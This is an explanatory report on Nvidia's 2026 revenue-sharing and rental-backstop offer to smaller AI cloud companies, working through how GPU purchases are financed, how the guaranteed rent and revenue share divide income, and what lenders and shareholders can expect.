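# Nvidia's 2026 revenue-sharing offer and what it means for smaller AI clouds and access to GPUs

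## What did Nvidia offer in July 2026, and to whom?

On 1 July 2026 the AI chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would use its credit to help smaller cloud companies finance large purchases of its processors, in return for a share of the revenue those processors earned. Reporters and analysts expected the offer to let companies buy processors they could not otherwise afford, help rivals to the largest cloud companies grow, and make Nvidia less dependent on a few very big buyers.

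Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) are installed in racks by the thousand. Companies use them to train AI models and to run the trained models, which the industry calls inference. Many companies that need GPUs don't own any and instead rent them from a cloud company, which fills a data centre with the machines and lets customers use them over the internet.

The largest cloud builders are called hyperscalers, and Fortune (2026) counts Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta among them. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, are much younger and smaller companies that mainly rent out GPUs for AI work. Nvidia calls them "AI clouds". Their customers include startups that build or run AI products. Nvidia calls these startups "AI natives".

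### One GPU, from sale to rental

Suppose Nvidia sells a GPU, perhaps through a manufacturer that builds it into a server, and a neocloud buys the server. The neocloud seldom has the cash, so a lender puts up most of the price. The neocloud then rents the server to a startup that, for example, runs AI models for software developers. The startup pays its rent with what it charges the developers, and the neocloud uses the rent to repay the lender. In an ordinary sale, Nvidia gets its money long before the neocloud collects any rent and has no further role.

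GPUs are usually rented by the GPU-hour, meaning one GPU for one hour. In a post about a separate financing scheme, Nvidia said a one-year rental of its older H100 cost about $2.35 per GPU-hour in March 2026, up from about $1.70 in October 2025. Reported rates for the newer B200 ranged from about $5.30 to $7.05. At $2.35, an H100 rented for every hour of the year would bring in about $20,600.

But GPUs do stand idle, and loan instalments are due regardless, so lenders ask to see an offtake contract, a customer's advance agreement to rent a set amount of computing capacity. They prefer it to be take-or-pay, meaning that the customer pays for all the agreed capacity even if it uses less. These contracts most often run for five years and are backed by a hyperscaler, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), which the chip-research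 firm SemiAnalysis published five days after Nvidia's announcement. A neocloud that wants to serve startups has few such contracts to show a bank.

### The announcement

Nvidia made its offer in a blog post by Colette Kress, then its finance chief, and Raj Mirpuri, its vice-president for AI clouds (Jander, 2026, *What's Up with NVIDIA's Latest Financial Model?*). Kress had become interim chief executive by November (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). She and Mirpuri began the post by saying that young AI companies had struggled to get costly infrastructure, "with even long-term commitments insufficient to unlock financing for compute".

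Nvidia offered neoclouds a "revenue-sharing and credit-support model". Neoclouds buy Nvidia's systems and use them to sell cloud services to AI startups, software vendors and other enterprises. Nvidia earns its "standard product revenue", the normal price of the hardware, plus "a share of the cloud revenue on the supported capacity". That share applies only to revenue from the GPUs backed by Nvidia's credit, not from anything else the neocloud rents out.

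Kress and Mirpuri named Sharon AI and Firmus as among the first neoclouds to take part. They also named the startups Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI, but only as examples of where demand was heading, not as signed customers. Startups that wanted capacity were to contact Sharon AI or Firmus.

The post did not explain the "credit support". That week, the news site The Information, in a report quoted at length by the newsletter writer Parekh in *AI*, said Nvidia was promising to rent neoclouds' unsold GPUs at a guaranteed rate, under a programme that some Nvidia staff called the AI Compute Partnership. The industry calls such a promise a backstop. It works like a take-or-pay contract with Nvidia as the customer of last resort. The neocloud looks for other renters first, and if it finds none, Nvidia pays a price agreed in advance. Backstops typically last six years, according to Nishball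 and colleagues.

Kress confirmed the outline on 26 August, in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). She described a take-or-pay commitment on "a portion of the facility's capacity", which guarantees the neocloud a minimum revenue, and a share for Nvidia of what the neocloud earns "above that floor". On her account, the neocloud keeps all revenue up to the minimum, whereas the July post could be read as giving Nvidia a share of all rent on the supported GPUs.

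The legal form is a little roundabout. In its quarterly filing for the period to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) explained that neoclouds buy its products while it commits to cloud service agreements with them, as though it meant to be the tenant itself. The neocloud can then stop serving Nvidia, without needing its consent, and sell the capacity to someone else at a better rate. Nvidia's obligation shrinks as other customers move in. Money can therefore pass between the parties in five ways:

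| Who pays | Who receives | What the payment is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neocloud | Nvidia | The GPUs, at the normal price |
| Neocloud | Lender | Interest and repayment of the loan that bought the GPUs |
| AI startup or other customer | Neocloud | Rent |
| Neocloud | Nvidia | The revenue share, from rent above the guaranteed minimum |
| Nvidia | Neocloud | Unsold capacity under the backstop, at the price agreed in advance |

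Nvidia had promised to buy spare capacity before. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed an order requiring Nvidia to buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers left unused through 2032, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). The July 2026 offer added a revenue share, and Nvidia was now advertising the arrangement to neoclouds in general.

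### A loose label

The Next Web's 2 July headline, *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (2026), is misleading in two ways.

Nvidia's agreements are with neoclouds. A startup signs an ordinary rental contract with the neocloud, at a price and length they negotiate, and nothing in Nvidia's post entitles the startup to pay late. The startup may still benefit indirectly, if there are more GPUs to rent or if the neocloud can accept a shorter commitment. Press coverage soon blurred this distinction. Outlook Business' *No Cash for GPUs?* (2026) opened by describing support for cloud providers, under a headline about letting startups scale, but later said that the programme was aimed mainly at researchers and early-stage startups.

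Nvidia seems to expect neoclouds to pay for its hardware upfront. The Next Web wrote that they would hand over a share of revenue "rather than paying the full cost upfront", but Nvidia's post doesn't mention deferring payment. In its later *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, Nvidia said it expected hardware revenue upfront, at the sale, with the revenue share to follow only if a neocloud's deal met certain criteria. Its quarterly filing for the same period adds that customers generally owe payment shortly after delivery. Nvidia sometimes allows between 90 days and a year, but for purchases by investment-grade customers, those whom credit-rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Small neoclouds are mostly in this programme because they have no such rating.

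On the August call, Kress said, "We're not making loans." Independent lenders assess each project and put up the money, and Nvidia, she said, gets "paid twice". The neocloud repays its lender over time. The revenue share is an extra charge for the guarantee, not payment for the chips in instalments.

The Next Web's article also includes most of this. It says that Nvidia collects its standard product revenue, that the arrangement "is not a loan", and that "the chips still cost what they cost". It is less accurate in saying that the model kept the exposure with Nvidia's partners instead of on Nvidia's own books. Nvidia pays no cash at the outset, but by 26 July it had commitments of $36 billion under these agreements, which it must honour to the extent that nobody else rents the GPUs.

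Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers to take a cut of AI cloud revenue* described another version of the offer, which it attributed to Bloomberg, in which developers receive "token credits" in exchange for a share of their future sales. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that an AI model reads and produces. Providers commonly charge by the token, so a token credit would be a prepaid allowance of model use. If the claim were right, a startup with no cash could run its product now and pay for the computing with part of its later revenue.

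That claim does not match Nvidia's text. Kress and Mirpuri mentioned tokens only as the output of data centres, and the revenue they proposed to share was the neocloud's. The quarterly filing also refers to revenue that AI clouds generate from third-party customers, which means the rent a startup pays, not the startup's own sales. Outlook Business, also working from Bloomberg's report, wrote in its opening sentence that cloud providers would give up the share of revenue, but in its summary that "customers" would, so the confusion may have arisen as outlets retold the story. A neocloud could still offer such a deal to its own customers, but Nvidia has not described one.

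### What July's reporting expected

Nvidia promised wider access to GPUs in its post, and outside analysts explained how the offer might provide it. Neoclouds had been insisting on long contracts because their own spending depended on them. Jander argued that Nvidia's backing would get them better terms from creditors, so they could afford to offer shorter contracts to organisations that had cash but not enough capital to build for themselves. Nishball and colleagues listed rentals of less than a year among the programme's aims. Their firm sells GPU price data and advice to lenders in this market, so they are well informed but also have an interest in its growth.

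Kress and Mirpuri's July post contains neither of the other two expectations and does not mention the hyperscalers. Outsiders inferred that the offer would strengthen the hyperscalers' competitors. Nishball and colleagues thought that a few years of support would let neoclouds build a record good enough to borrow on their own. The State of AI's *Nvidia to Take a Cut of Some Customers' Sales* (2026) noted that hyperscalers would be competing with companies financially backed by the hyperscalers' own chip supplier, and said this might attract antitrust attention.

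The idea that Nvidia wanted a broader set of customers came largely from The Information, whose account *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) summarised on 3 July. According to the passages Parekh quoted, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Meta and Google buy a majority of Nvidia's chips, and many of them are developing competing chips. A neocloud is a safer customer in that one respect. Kress came close to saying so on the August call, when she described a massive market beyond the hyperscalers made up of "customers with no interest in designing their own custom silicon".

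Investors were less enthusiastic, and Nvidia's shares fell on the day of the announcement. Jander attributed this partly to doubts about demand and partly to unease over circular financing, in which a supplier funds or guarantees its own customers. But the fall is weak evidence of what investors thought of the offer itself, because Bloomberg reported the same day that Meta was preparing to sell computing capacity, which some took as a sign that the biggest buyers had bought too much.

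All of these forecasts date from the first days of the programme, when few of its terms were public. Tom's Hardware noted that neither Nvidia nor its partners had disclosed the percentages of revenue to be shared. The State of AI, citing The Information, added only that Nvidia's share falls over the life of a contract. According to The Next Web, Nvidia also had not disclosed how many neoclouds it expected to sign, or whether later partners would get the same terms as Sharon AI and Firmus. Nishball and colleagues expected each neocloud to negotiate its own guaranteed prices and revenue share, so figures published for one deal would be a poor guide to the others. The post gave no rules on who qualified. Less than two months later, PYMNTS reported that Nvidia had pulled back from some of the deals.

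## Why could smaller AI clouds not borrow enough to buy GPUs?

A neocloud that wants to install thousands of GPUs needs money, customers and a building with enough electricity, which Nishball and colleagues call capital, offtake and data centres. These are hard to secure because whoever supplies one wants to see the others in place first.

Lenders ask for an offtake contract from a customer with an investment-grade credit rating. The customer asks whether the neocloud has enough cash for the equipment deposits, because without them it can't buy the GPUs it is promising. That cash has to come from shareholders, who ask whether a customer and a lender are already lined up. Data-centre landlords also ask about the customer and the loan before they lease out space. A neocloud can build its own data centre instead, but then it needs even more capital.

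Data-centre leases can also last much longer than customer contracts. Nvidia has signed some leases of about 15 years that it expects to pass on to other companies, according to company commentary quoted in Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27*. The usual offtake contract lasts five years, and a startup may want its GPUs for less than one. A neocloud with a 15-year lease would still owe rent for about a decade after its first big contract ran out.

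Neoclouds have still managed to build, which Nishball and colleagues credit to inventive deal structures, private equity firms that brought the parties together, and a fair amount of risk-taking. But a new company without a rich sponsor has trouble finding anyone willing to commit first.

### The loan that lenders would make

A contract with a hyperscaler solves most of this. In March 2026 CoreWeave closed an $8.5 billion loan for equipment to serve a customer it described only as a "leading AI enterprise". Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) identified the customer as Meta and put its contracts at $19 billion or more. That is more than twice the loan, although the rent also has to pay for power, space and staff.

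CoreWeave put the project in a subsidiary, and the lenders have a claim on substantially all of that subsidiary's assets, including the GPUs and the customer contract. CoreWeave said the loan is non-recourse, so if the project fails, the lenders can take those assets but can't pursue the rest of the company. CoreWeave draws the money in stages and must repay it by March 2032. Moody's rated the loan A3, well inside investment grade.

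CoreWeave's lenders were mainly judging Meta's ability to pay. Nishball and colleagues note that Meta's five-year bonds yielded about 5.0%, while CoreWeave paid about 5.9% on the fixed-rate part of its loan. They interpret the extra 0.9 percentage points as what lenders charged for the risk that CoreWeave would fail to deliver what Meta had ordered.

Lenders and neoclouds both benefit from five-year, take-or-pay contracts with hyperscalers. The lender can expect the rent to repay most or all of its loan, so it depends little on the resale value of the GPUs. It also doesn't have to predict which AI products will sell. The neocloud gets a much lower interest rate and has one large customer to serve instead of hundreds. These contracts therefore became the standard, and Nishball and colleagues wrote in July that outside them "the appetite to lend drops off almost entirely".

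As a result, neoclouds could most easily finance GPUs for companies that already had plenty of their own. Those companies can't guarantee everyone else's borrowing forever. Nishball and colleagues forecast more than $7 trillion of outstanding AI debt by 2029, which they think is far more than the hyperscalers could support.

### Why a hundred startups did not count as one Meta

A neocloud that rents the same number of GPUs to a hundred startups, each for a year, may well earn more in the first year than it would from Meta, because short rentals usually cost more per hour. But the loan runs for about five years, and the lender has to guess what the GPUs will earn in the other four.

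A lender has little information for predicting GPU rents. Neoclouds and their customers negotiate rents privately and seldom publish them, so there are few reliable price indices. There is also no active derivatives market where a lender could see what others expect rents to be or insure itself against a fall. A bank lending to an oil company has both price indices and a derivatives market. The GPU prices that are available are volatile. H100 rents rose 38% in the five months to March 2026, according to Nvidia's figures. That rise benefited GPU owners, but a lender will recognize that rents that can rise so fast might also fall.

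If the borrower defaults, the lender can repossess the GPUs and sell them, but their resale value is uncertain too. Nvidia brings out new hardware about once a year. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) lists the next two generations as Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, so a GPU bought in 2026 will have several successors before a five-year loan ends. Lenders would also tend to repossess GPUs when few people wanted to rent them, which is a bad time to sell.

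Nvidia argues that its hardware keeps its value unusually well. Its A100, introduced in 2020, is still in commercial use, and customers continue to sign multi-year contracts for it. Software updates make installed GPUs more productive, and because nearly every cloud uses the same Nvidia platform, one operator's machines can serve another's customers. These are reasonable points, and six years of use is longer than the term of most GPU loans. But Nvidia is the seller, and the price data cover a period when GPUs were scarce and old ones were easy to rent out. Nobody yet knows how much tens of billions of dollars' worth of used GPUs would sell for if supply exceeded demand.

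Banks are also unfamiliar with GPU rental. They lend to petrochemical companies and memory chip makers, whose prices swing widely, because they have decades of records to consult. GPU rental has no such history. To judge a neocloud with many customers, a bank would have to understand how much AI use will grow, how many GPUs that use requires and whether the operator runs its machines well. Nishball and colleagues say most banks have only a "nascent understanding" of the business and prefer to rely on a hyperscaler's credit rating.

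A hundred customers are safer for a lender than one if they are unlikely to fail together, as with restaurants in different towns. AI startups are more alike, because many depend on the same venture capital investors and on continued enthusiasm for the same technology. If either dries up, a lot of them will cut their spending at once. A varied group that included hospitals or manufacturers might be a better risk, but a lender would need records of how such customers behave.

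Lenders appear to have had plenty of money for one kind of borrower, rather than too little for anyone. The CoreWeave loan attracted more offers than CoreWeave needed, although *Nvidia's Next Move?* (Patrizio, 2026) says banks and venture funds didn't have enough for deals of this size. In August the head of Goldman Sachs, David Solomon, said the markets were signalling "lots of capital available", but he had an interest in saying so because his bank was about to arrange some of the lending.

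### What the wrong customers cost

CoreWeave is useful for measuring the gap because it has borrowed in several ways within a few months.

| CoreWeave's borrowing | What lenders can claim | Interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $8.5 billion loan, March 2026 | GPUs and contracts with Meta | About 5.9% fixed, or SOFR plus 2.25 points |
| $3.1 billion loan, May 2026 | GPUs and related equipment | SOFR plus 4.50 points |
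| Unsecured five-year bonds, July 2026 | No particular assets | About 10% |
| Bonds, October 2026 | Not stated | Above 15% |

SOFR is the benchmark overnight interest rate for dollar loans. If it stayed near the level implied by the March loan, the interest rate on the May loan was a little over 8%. This is a rough calculation, not a published rate.

A neocloud building for short-term customers without a guarantee would have needed unsecured loans. If it bought $100 million of equipment and borrowed $75 million, the middle of the 70–80% range that Nishball and colleagues give as normal, it would owe about $4.4 million in first-year interest at 5.9% and $7.5 million at 10%.

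That $3 million or so makes a large difference in a business with thin profits. Nishball and colleagues modelled a GPU project twice, changing only the cost of its funding. At 5.62%, the neocloud kept 14.8% of its revenue as profit before tax. At 10%, it kept 5.4%, nearly two-thirds less. They estimated that a top neocloud would pay 10%, and expected smaller companies with shorter records to pay more, if they could borrow at all.

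SemiAnalysis sells advice to lenders and runs a rating system for neoclouds, and some of what it says lenders lack resembles what it sells. The borrowing costs are easy to check because CoreWeave published the rate on its loan and investors trade its bonds. The margins come from a private model, and different assumptions about rents or electricity would change them. There is little doubt that margins fall, but the exact size of the fall is less certain.

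The 10% figure from July was soon out of date. Parekh reported that in the week of 23 October, shares in CoreWeave and two other neoclouds, Nebius and IREN, fell by 15 to 20%, and yields on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15%. A bond's yield changes with its market price, so CoreWeave did not owe more on the bonds it had already sold, but it would presumably have had to pay a similar rate on new unsecured borrowing. Nvidia had by then been advertising its revenue-sharing offer for nearly four months, so the offer had not reassured investors about neoclouds in general.

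Some lenders had meanwhile begun to relax their standard loan terms. CoreWeave's May loan was the first of its kind that banks sold to a wide group of investors, who can trade it among themselves, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). CoreWeave said investor demand lowered the interest rate by half a percentage point during the sale. In August, the company closed another loan, for $2.6 billion, which broadened the range of customer contracts that could support such financing, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented the lenders.

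Some lending against riskier contracts was therefore still available, at least to CoreWeave, but it cost more. CoreWeave is also not typical of small neoclouds. It has been listed on Nasdaq since 2025, and by March 2026 it had raised about $28 billion in debt and equity commitments within a year.

### Other ways to pay

A neocloud can also sell shares. It needs some equity anyway, because a lender that advances 70–80% of the price leaves the rest to the owners. Shareholders don't require monthly repayments, but they own part of the company and, like lenders, prefer it to have a customer first. A neocloud can't count on the stock market either. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang: neocloud demand is 'off the charts'* that Firmus, one of Nvidia's first two partners, tried to list its shares and failed, and that by October it was in talks with Nvidia about support. Nvidia has invested, or agreed to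 invest, more than $7 billion in neoclouds. Parekh explains that this helps them cover the part of the price that lenders don't.

Customers can also pay in advance. In mid-2026 some neoclouds asked for enough upfront to buy the GPUs. This helps the neocloud, but a startup customer then has to find the capital instead.

Suppliers sometimes give buyers longer to pay. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, calculated that the average time Nvidia waited to be paid rose from 45 to 60 days, and took this as a sign that Nvidia was giving more time to the buyers driving its fastest growth. The average could also have risen because more sales came late in the quarter. Either way, 15 more days doesn't help much with a purchase that takes five years to pay off.

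A neocloud could also ask its chip supplier to become its customer, and Nvidia had agreed to this before July 2026. In September 2025, it promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. This is closer to insurance than to a regular rental, and it costs Nvidia little as long as other customers keep renting. Nvidia also reportedly agreed to rent GPU capacity from Lambda for $1.5 billion, which gave Lambda a fairly predictable income. In both cases, a lender could look to Nvidia, whose credit rating is as good as a hyperscaler's, for part of the rent.

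Nvidia's rival AMD did much the same. According to Nishball and colleagues, from 2025 it promised cloud companies that if they bought more of its GPUs, it would rent back a good part of any capacity they failed to sell, for its own software developers to use. AMD made the offer to Amazon and Oracle as well as to smaller companies such as Vultr and TensorWave, so it was partly meant to win sales from Nvidia, not only to make up for buyers' poor credit.

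Nvidia has also started to guarantee some neoclouds' data-centre leases, and would owe at most $3.5 billion if all those neoclouds defaulted, according to the commentary that Peddie quotes. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a single campus in Ohio, whose tenant will be OpenAI. These figures suggest that neoclouds have received only a small share of Nvidia's guarantees.

### The $500 billion platforms

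On 10 August 2026, nearly six weeks after the revenue-sharing offer, Nvidia (2026) announced a much larger plan with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. These firms would set up "compute financing platforms" to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The published terms give small neoclouds little assurance that the plan would solve their borrowing problem.

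Nvidia described the $500 billion as the total that the platforms are designed to raise from outside investors over time, not a single fund or a commitment to any one customer. Nobody has set this money aside. The firms had signed memorandums of understanding, which are statements of intent, and according to the announcement the partnerships still needed final agreements. Nvidia repeated that condition in its results on 26 August, and no final agreement seems to have been announced since. Some of the money may not be new. *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) reports that executives said many deals already under way would count towards the total.

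Their article also gives the fullest account of how the financing would work. A platform would set up a company to borrow from investors, perhaps tens of billions of dollars at a time, with the computing equipment as collateral. The company would then lease the equipment to Nvidia's customers, who would pay rent instead of borrowing the purchase price. Customers could also keep the GPUs off their own books, as The Next Web's *Nvidia calms its own credit market* points out, which would leave them more room for other borrowing.

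The August announcement names "leading frontier AI labs, enterprises and AI clouds" as the intended users, so neoclouds are eligible in principle. Nvidia's accompanying post adds the word "qualified" without defining it. Neither document gives a minimum size or credit rating, and the only detail on price is the announcement's promise of "attractive rates". The financial firms will assess each project separately on its customer, demand, how fully the GPUs will be used, cash flow and resale value. Neoclouds with short contracts already struggled on much the same points. Brush and colleagues reported that the executives expected to concentrate on Nvidia's largest customers.

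Nvidia may reduce investors' uncertainty about the equipment's resale value. In some cases it will support that value, for up to 25% of what it calls "an opportunity", but it has not published a formula. If the percentage applied to the cost of a $100 million project, Nvidia would support at most $25 million of the GPUs' resale value, and investors would bear the rest of the risk.

That could reassure a lender worried about old GPUs, but it would not cover loan instalments while the GPUs stood idle. Idle GPUs are the more immediate danger for a neocloud whose customers leave after a year. The revenue-sharing offer addresses this danger directly because Nvidia promises to pay rent, so banks can decide how much to lend by assuming Nvidia is the only tenant.

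## How do the revenue guarantee and the revenue share work?

Nvidia and the neocloud agree at the outset what Nvidia would pay under the guarantee, so banks can treat Nvidia as the only tenant. Nishball and colleagues give the most detailed public account of the contract. The contract usually lasts six years, and the backstop price per GPU-hour varies over that time. Nvidia receives a share only of the rent above that price.

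Neither side wants Nvidia to end up renting the GPUs, and the backstop price is low enough to give the neocloud a strong reason to find other customers. In Nishball and colleagues' example for the GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation of GPUs, the backstop price is $3.68 in the first year and averages $2.36 over all six years, which implies an average of about $2.10 over the last five. In July 2026, when they wrote, a customer willing to sign for six years at a fixed price would have paid about $4.00.

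A falling price makes sense for Nvidia because GPUs usually rent for less as newer ones appear. Nishball and colleagues put their example near the lower end of the likely range and expected most neoclouds to negotiate higher amounts. The guarantee Sharon AI disclosed averages about the same as their example.

### Dividing the rent

Call the rent that customers pay P, the backstop price B and Nvidia's share s. When P is above B, an hour's rent divides like this:

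- The neocloud keeps B + (1 − s)(P − B).
- Nvidia receives s(P − B).

When P is below B, the neocloud can rent the GPU to Nvidia instead and receive B.

In the first year of the example, the neocloud rents to startups on one-year contracts at $6.75 per GPU-hour. That is $3.07 more than the backstop price of $3.68. Nishball and colleagues assume that Nvidia takes 40% of the excess, or $1.23. The neocloud keeps the other $1.84 plus the $3.68 backstop price, for a total of $5.52. On 10,000 GPUs rented out all year, Nvidia would collect about $108 million.

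The 40% share is an assumption. It applies only to the excess, so Nvidia would get about 18% of the whole rent. At a 20% share, Nvidia would get $0.61 an hour and the neocloud $6.14. At 60%, Nvidia would get $1.84 and the neocloud $4.91.

Now suppose rents drop to $3.00 while the backstop price is still $3.68. The neocloud would do better to rent to Nvidia, which pays $0.68 more than the market. Nvidia gets no revenue share, but it can use the GPU. If it would otherwise have rented one elsewhere for $3.00, it has overpaid by $0.68. If it has no use for the GPU, it has lost the full $3.68.

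Nvidia has some use for spare GPUs. Its quarterly filing for the period to 26 July lists a separate $29 billion of cloud commitments for its own research, including work on its open AI models and its software for self-driving vehicles. Nvidia could presumably use some backstopped GPUs for this work instead of renting others. But that would help less if many neoclouds ran out of customers at once.

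With a backstop price of $3.68 and a 40% share, the results for one GPU-hour are:

| Rent available from customers | Neocloud's revenue without the backstop | Neocloud's revenue with it | What Nvidia receives or pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $6.75 | $6.75 | $5.52 | Receives $1.23 |
| $5.00 | $5.00 | $4.47 | Receives $0.53 |
| $3.68 | $3.68 | $3.68 | Nothing |
| $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.68 | Pays $3.68 and gets the GPU |
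| No customer | $0 | $3.68 | Pays $3.68 and gets the GPU |

A rent of $3.00 falls short only while the backstop price is higher than that. If the backstop price were $2.10 in a later year, the same rent would exceed it by $0.90. Nvidia would collect $0.36 and the neocloud would keep $2.64.

Nvidia doesn't appear to top up low rents, because its commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity. A neocloud that rents to a startup for $3.00 would then receive $3.00, not the $3.68 backstop price. It therefore has little reason to rent for less than the backstop price, unless it wants to keep a customer through a difficult period. In a weak market, backstopped GPUs might go to Nvidia while startups that could afford $3.00 went without.

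### What Nvidia has confirmed

Nvidia's August earnings call and quarterly filing together confirm the guaranteed minimum, Nvidia's share of revenue above it and the neocloud's freedom to rent to others. Nvidia has not published the usual contract length, the backstop prices or its percentage of the revenue, so those figures still come from Nishball and colleagues' reporting and modelling.

The filing offers a rough check on the length. It breaks down Nvidia's $36 billion of commitments under these agreements by financial year, each of which ends in late January. It lists nothing for the rest of fiscal 2027, $6 billion for 2028, $8 billion for 2029, $7 billion for 2030, $6 billion for 2031 and $9 billion for later years. Six-year contracts with falling backstop prices would produce a pattern like this, with commitments rising as new data centres opened and then declining with the prices.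 Contracts of other lengths with different starting dates could too, so the schedule is consistent with the six-year account but doesn't prove it.

The per-hour example also leaves out that Nvidia guarantees only part of a data centre's capacity, and Kress didn't say how much. If Nvidia backed 600 of a data centre's 1,000 GPUs and every customer left, it would pay $3.68 an hour for each of those 600 and nothing for the other 400. That averages about $2.21 an hour per GPU, well below what a bank would have expected if it had counted on $3.68 for every one.

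The neocloud's income also depends on whether Nvidia compares rents with the backstop price GPU by GPU or pools them first. Suppose a neocloud rents out half its GPUs at $6.75 an hour and can't rent out the rest. If the contract treats each GPU separately, the neocloud keeps $5.52 an hour on the rented half and gets $3.68 from Nvidia on the idle half, for an average of $4.60. If the contract pools the revenue, the average rent across all the GPUs is $3.38, so Nvidia takes no share and pays just enough to bring the average up to $3.68.

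That is a difference of $0.92 per GPU-hour, even though the same customers pay the same rents. Nvidia's filing suggests the contracts treat capacity separately, because its commitment falls as other customers take up GPUs. But Kress described the share in terms of the neocloud's revenue above a floor, which could mean either. Nvidia also hasn't specified the criteria a deal must meet before Nvidia takes a share.

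Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds take effect only once those companies have obtained further financing, according to DoNews' *英伟达：与新云协议相关的承诺总额为320亿美元*, a report on the November earnings call. Since the lender wants Nvidia's commitment before it lends, the neocloud presumably has to arrange both at about the same time.

### How a bank decides what to lend

A bank starts with two ratios. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan divided by the value of the equipment it pays for, so a $75 million loan on $100 million of equipment has a ratio of 75%. The debt service coverage ratio is a project's cash flow divided by the interest and principal due in the same period. At a coverage ratio of 1, the project has exactly enough cash to pay the lender.

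Banks calculate the coverage ratio as if Nvidia were already renting the GPUs at the backstop price. Nishball and colleagues report that banks want a ratio of at least 1.3, particularly in the first few years, and make the loan small enough to reach it. The resulting loan is usually 70–80% of the equipment's value.

The backstop price is the only rent the bank can know years in advance, and Nvidia, which would pay it, has credit ratings of AA and Aa2, near the top of the scale. The margin above 1 allows for problems that Nvidia's guarantee doesn't cover, such as higher electricity bills or equipment failures.

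The backstop price determines the size of the loan, as an invented example shows. A neocloud buys $100 million of equipment and borrows $75 million for six years at 7%, repaid in equal yearly payments. It owes about $15.7 million a year and needs cash flow of 1.3 times that amount, or about $20.5 million. If Nvidia would pay $26 million a year in rent and running costs are $5.5 million, the neocloud just meets the requirement.

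If the backstop price were 10% lower, Nvidia's rent would fall to $23.4 million. Running costs would stay the same, so cash flow would fall by about 13%, to $17.9 million. The bank would lend only about $66 million, and shareholders would have to put in $34 million instead of $25 million.

A neocloud with little capital may therefore care more about the backstop price than Nvidia's percentage, because a higher backstop price gets it a larger loan at the start. A lower revenue share only increases its profit later, if rents stay high. The share doesn't affect the bank's test, because Nvidia takes nothing when rents are at or below the backstop price.

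Nishball and colleagues expected interest rates on these loans to be between the about 5.9% CoreWeave pays on its loan backed by Meta's contracts and the about 10% it pays on its unsecured bonds. Banks start from their usual hyperscaler deal and substitute Nvidia's credit rating for the hyperscaler's. They will probably charge more at first because the structure is new to them and the neocloud still has to run the GPUs properly.

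CoreWeave's unsecured borrowing has become much more expensive since then. The cost of a backstopped loan may not rise as much, because the lender is relying mainly on Nvidia to pay. But a bank that doubts a neocloud can keep its machines running will still want a higher rate, and Nvidia's credit rating doesn't reduce that risk.

According to Nishball and colleagues, the most careful lenders look beyond the backstop to the neocloud's operations, customers, prices and sales plan, sometimes with paid help from SemiAnalysis. But SemiAnalysis's own description of the loan test suggests that the bank can accept the risk even if it believes little of the sales plan.

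### What the neocloud can expect to earn

Nishball and colleagues compare projects by their internal rate of return, the yearly discount rate at which the present value of a project's future cash flows equals its cost. It is rather like the interest rate on a savings account, earned only on the money still tied up in the project.

In the model, a neocloud that rents out capacity on one-year contracts earns 25.4% a year with the backstop. Without the backstop, it earns 40.7% at the same prices because Nvidia takes no share. If the neocloud has to rent the capacity to Nvidia, its return is zero or slightly negative, but it can still make its loan payments, which is why a bank would accept the arrangement.

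Shareholders can lose most of their investment even if the project breaks even. In the earlier example of $100 million of equipment and a $75 million loan at 7%, a project that broke even would produce $100 million of cash over six years after running costs, excluding any resale value of the GPUs. The lender would receive about $94 million of that in interest and principal, leaving shareholders with less than $6 million of the $25 million they put in.

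On the same figures, banks can't have a coverage ratio of 1.3 in every year, because that would require about $123 million of cash and a project with a zero return produces only $100 million. The backstop price is highest at the start, so the project could meet the ratio in the early years and fall short later. This may be why banks care most about the first few years. They would presumably want the neocloud to repay faster early on, or to save some of the early cash instead of paying it out to shareholders.

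The neocloud has a strong reason to keep selling, because Nvidia's guarantee protects its lender quite well but its shareholders only a little. If the neocloud stopped looking for customers, its shareholders would lose most of the money they had put in. A higher backstop price would make the neocloud safer, but it would also increase the temptation to let Nvidia rent everything.

### Why give up part of the rent?

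The 40.7% return assumes that the neocloud already has the GPUs. Nishball and colleagues write that "without the backstop, there would be no cluster!" A neocloud that can't borrow without a guarantee is therefore choosing between a 25.4% return and no project.

The loan is probably worth more to a neocloud than the backstop's protection, which would be poor value as insurance alone. Suppose first-year rents could be either $6.75 or $3.00 an hour. The neocloud gives up $1.23 an hour at the higher rent and gains $0.68 at the lower one, so it would break even only if the lower rent had about a 64% chance. If the bad case were having no customers at all, the gain would be $3.68 and a 25% chance would be enough. A neocloud that thought either risk was that high probably shouldn't be building.

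So the offer should appeal least to neoclouds that can raise money in other ways. A neocloud with a six-year customer paying $4.00 an hour could borrow against that contract and keep all the rent. Under a backstop averaging $2.36 with a 40% share, it would pay Nvidia about $0.66 an hour for a guarantee it didn't need. Nishball and colleagues call combining a long-term contract with the backstop an oxymoron, and they say it would also defeat the programme's purpose of making shorter rentals available.

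The same is true of a neocloud whose customers pay enough in advance to cover the equipment. It has invested none of its own money, so its rate of return is theoretically infinite. The backstop suits a neocloud whose customers can't or won't pay that much in advance.

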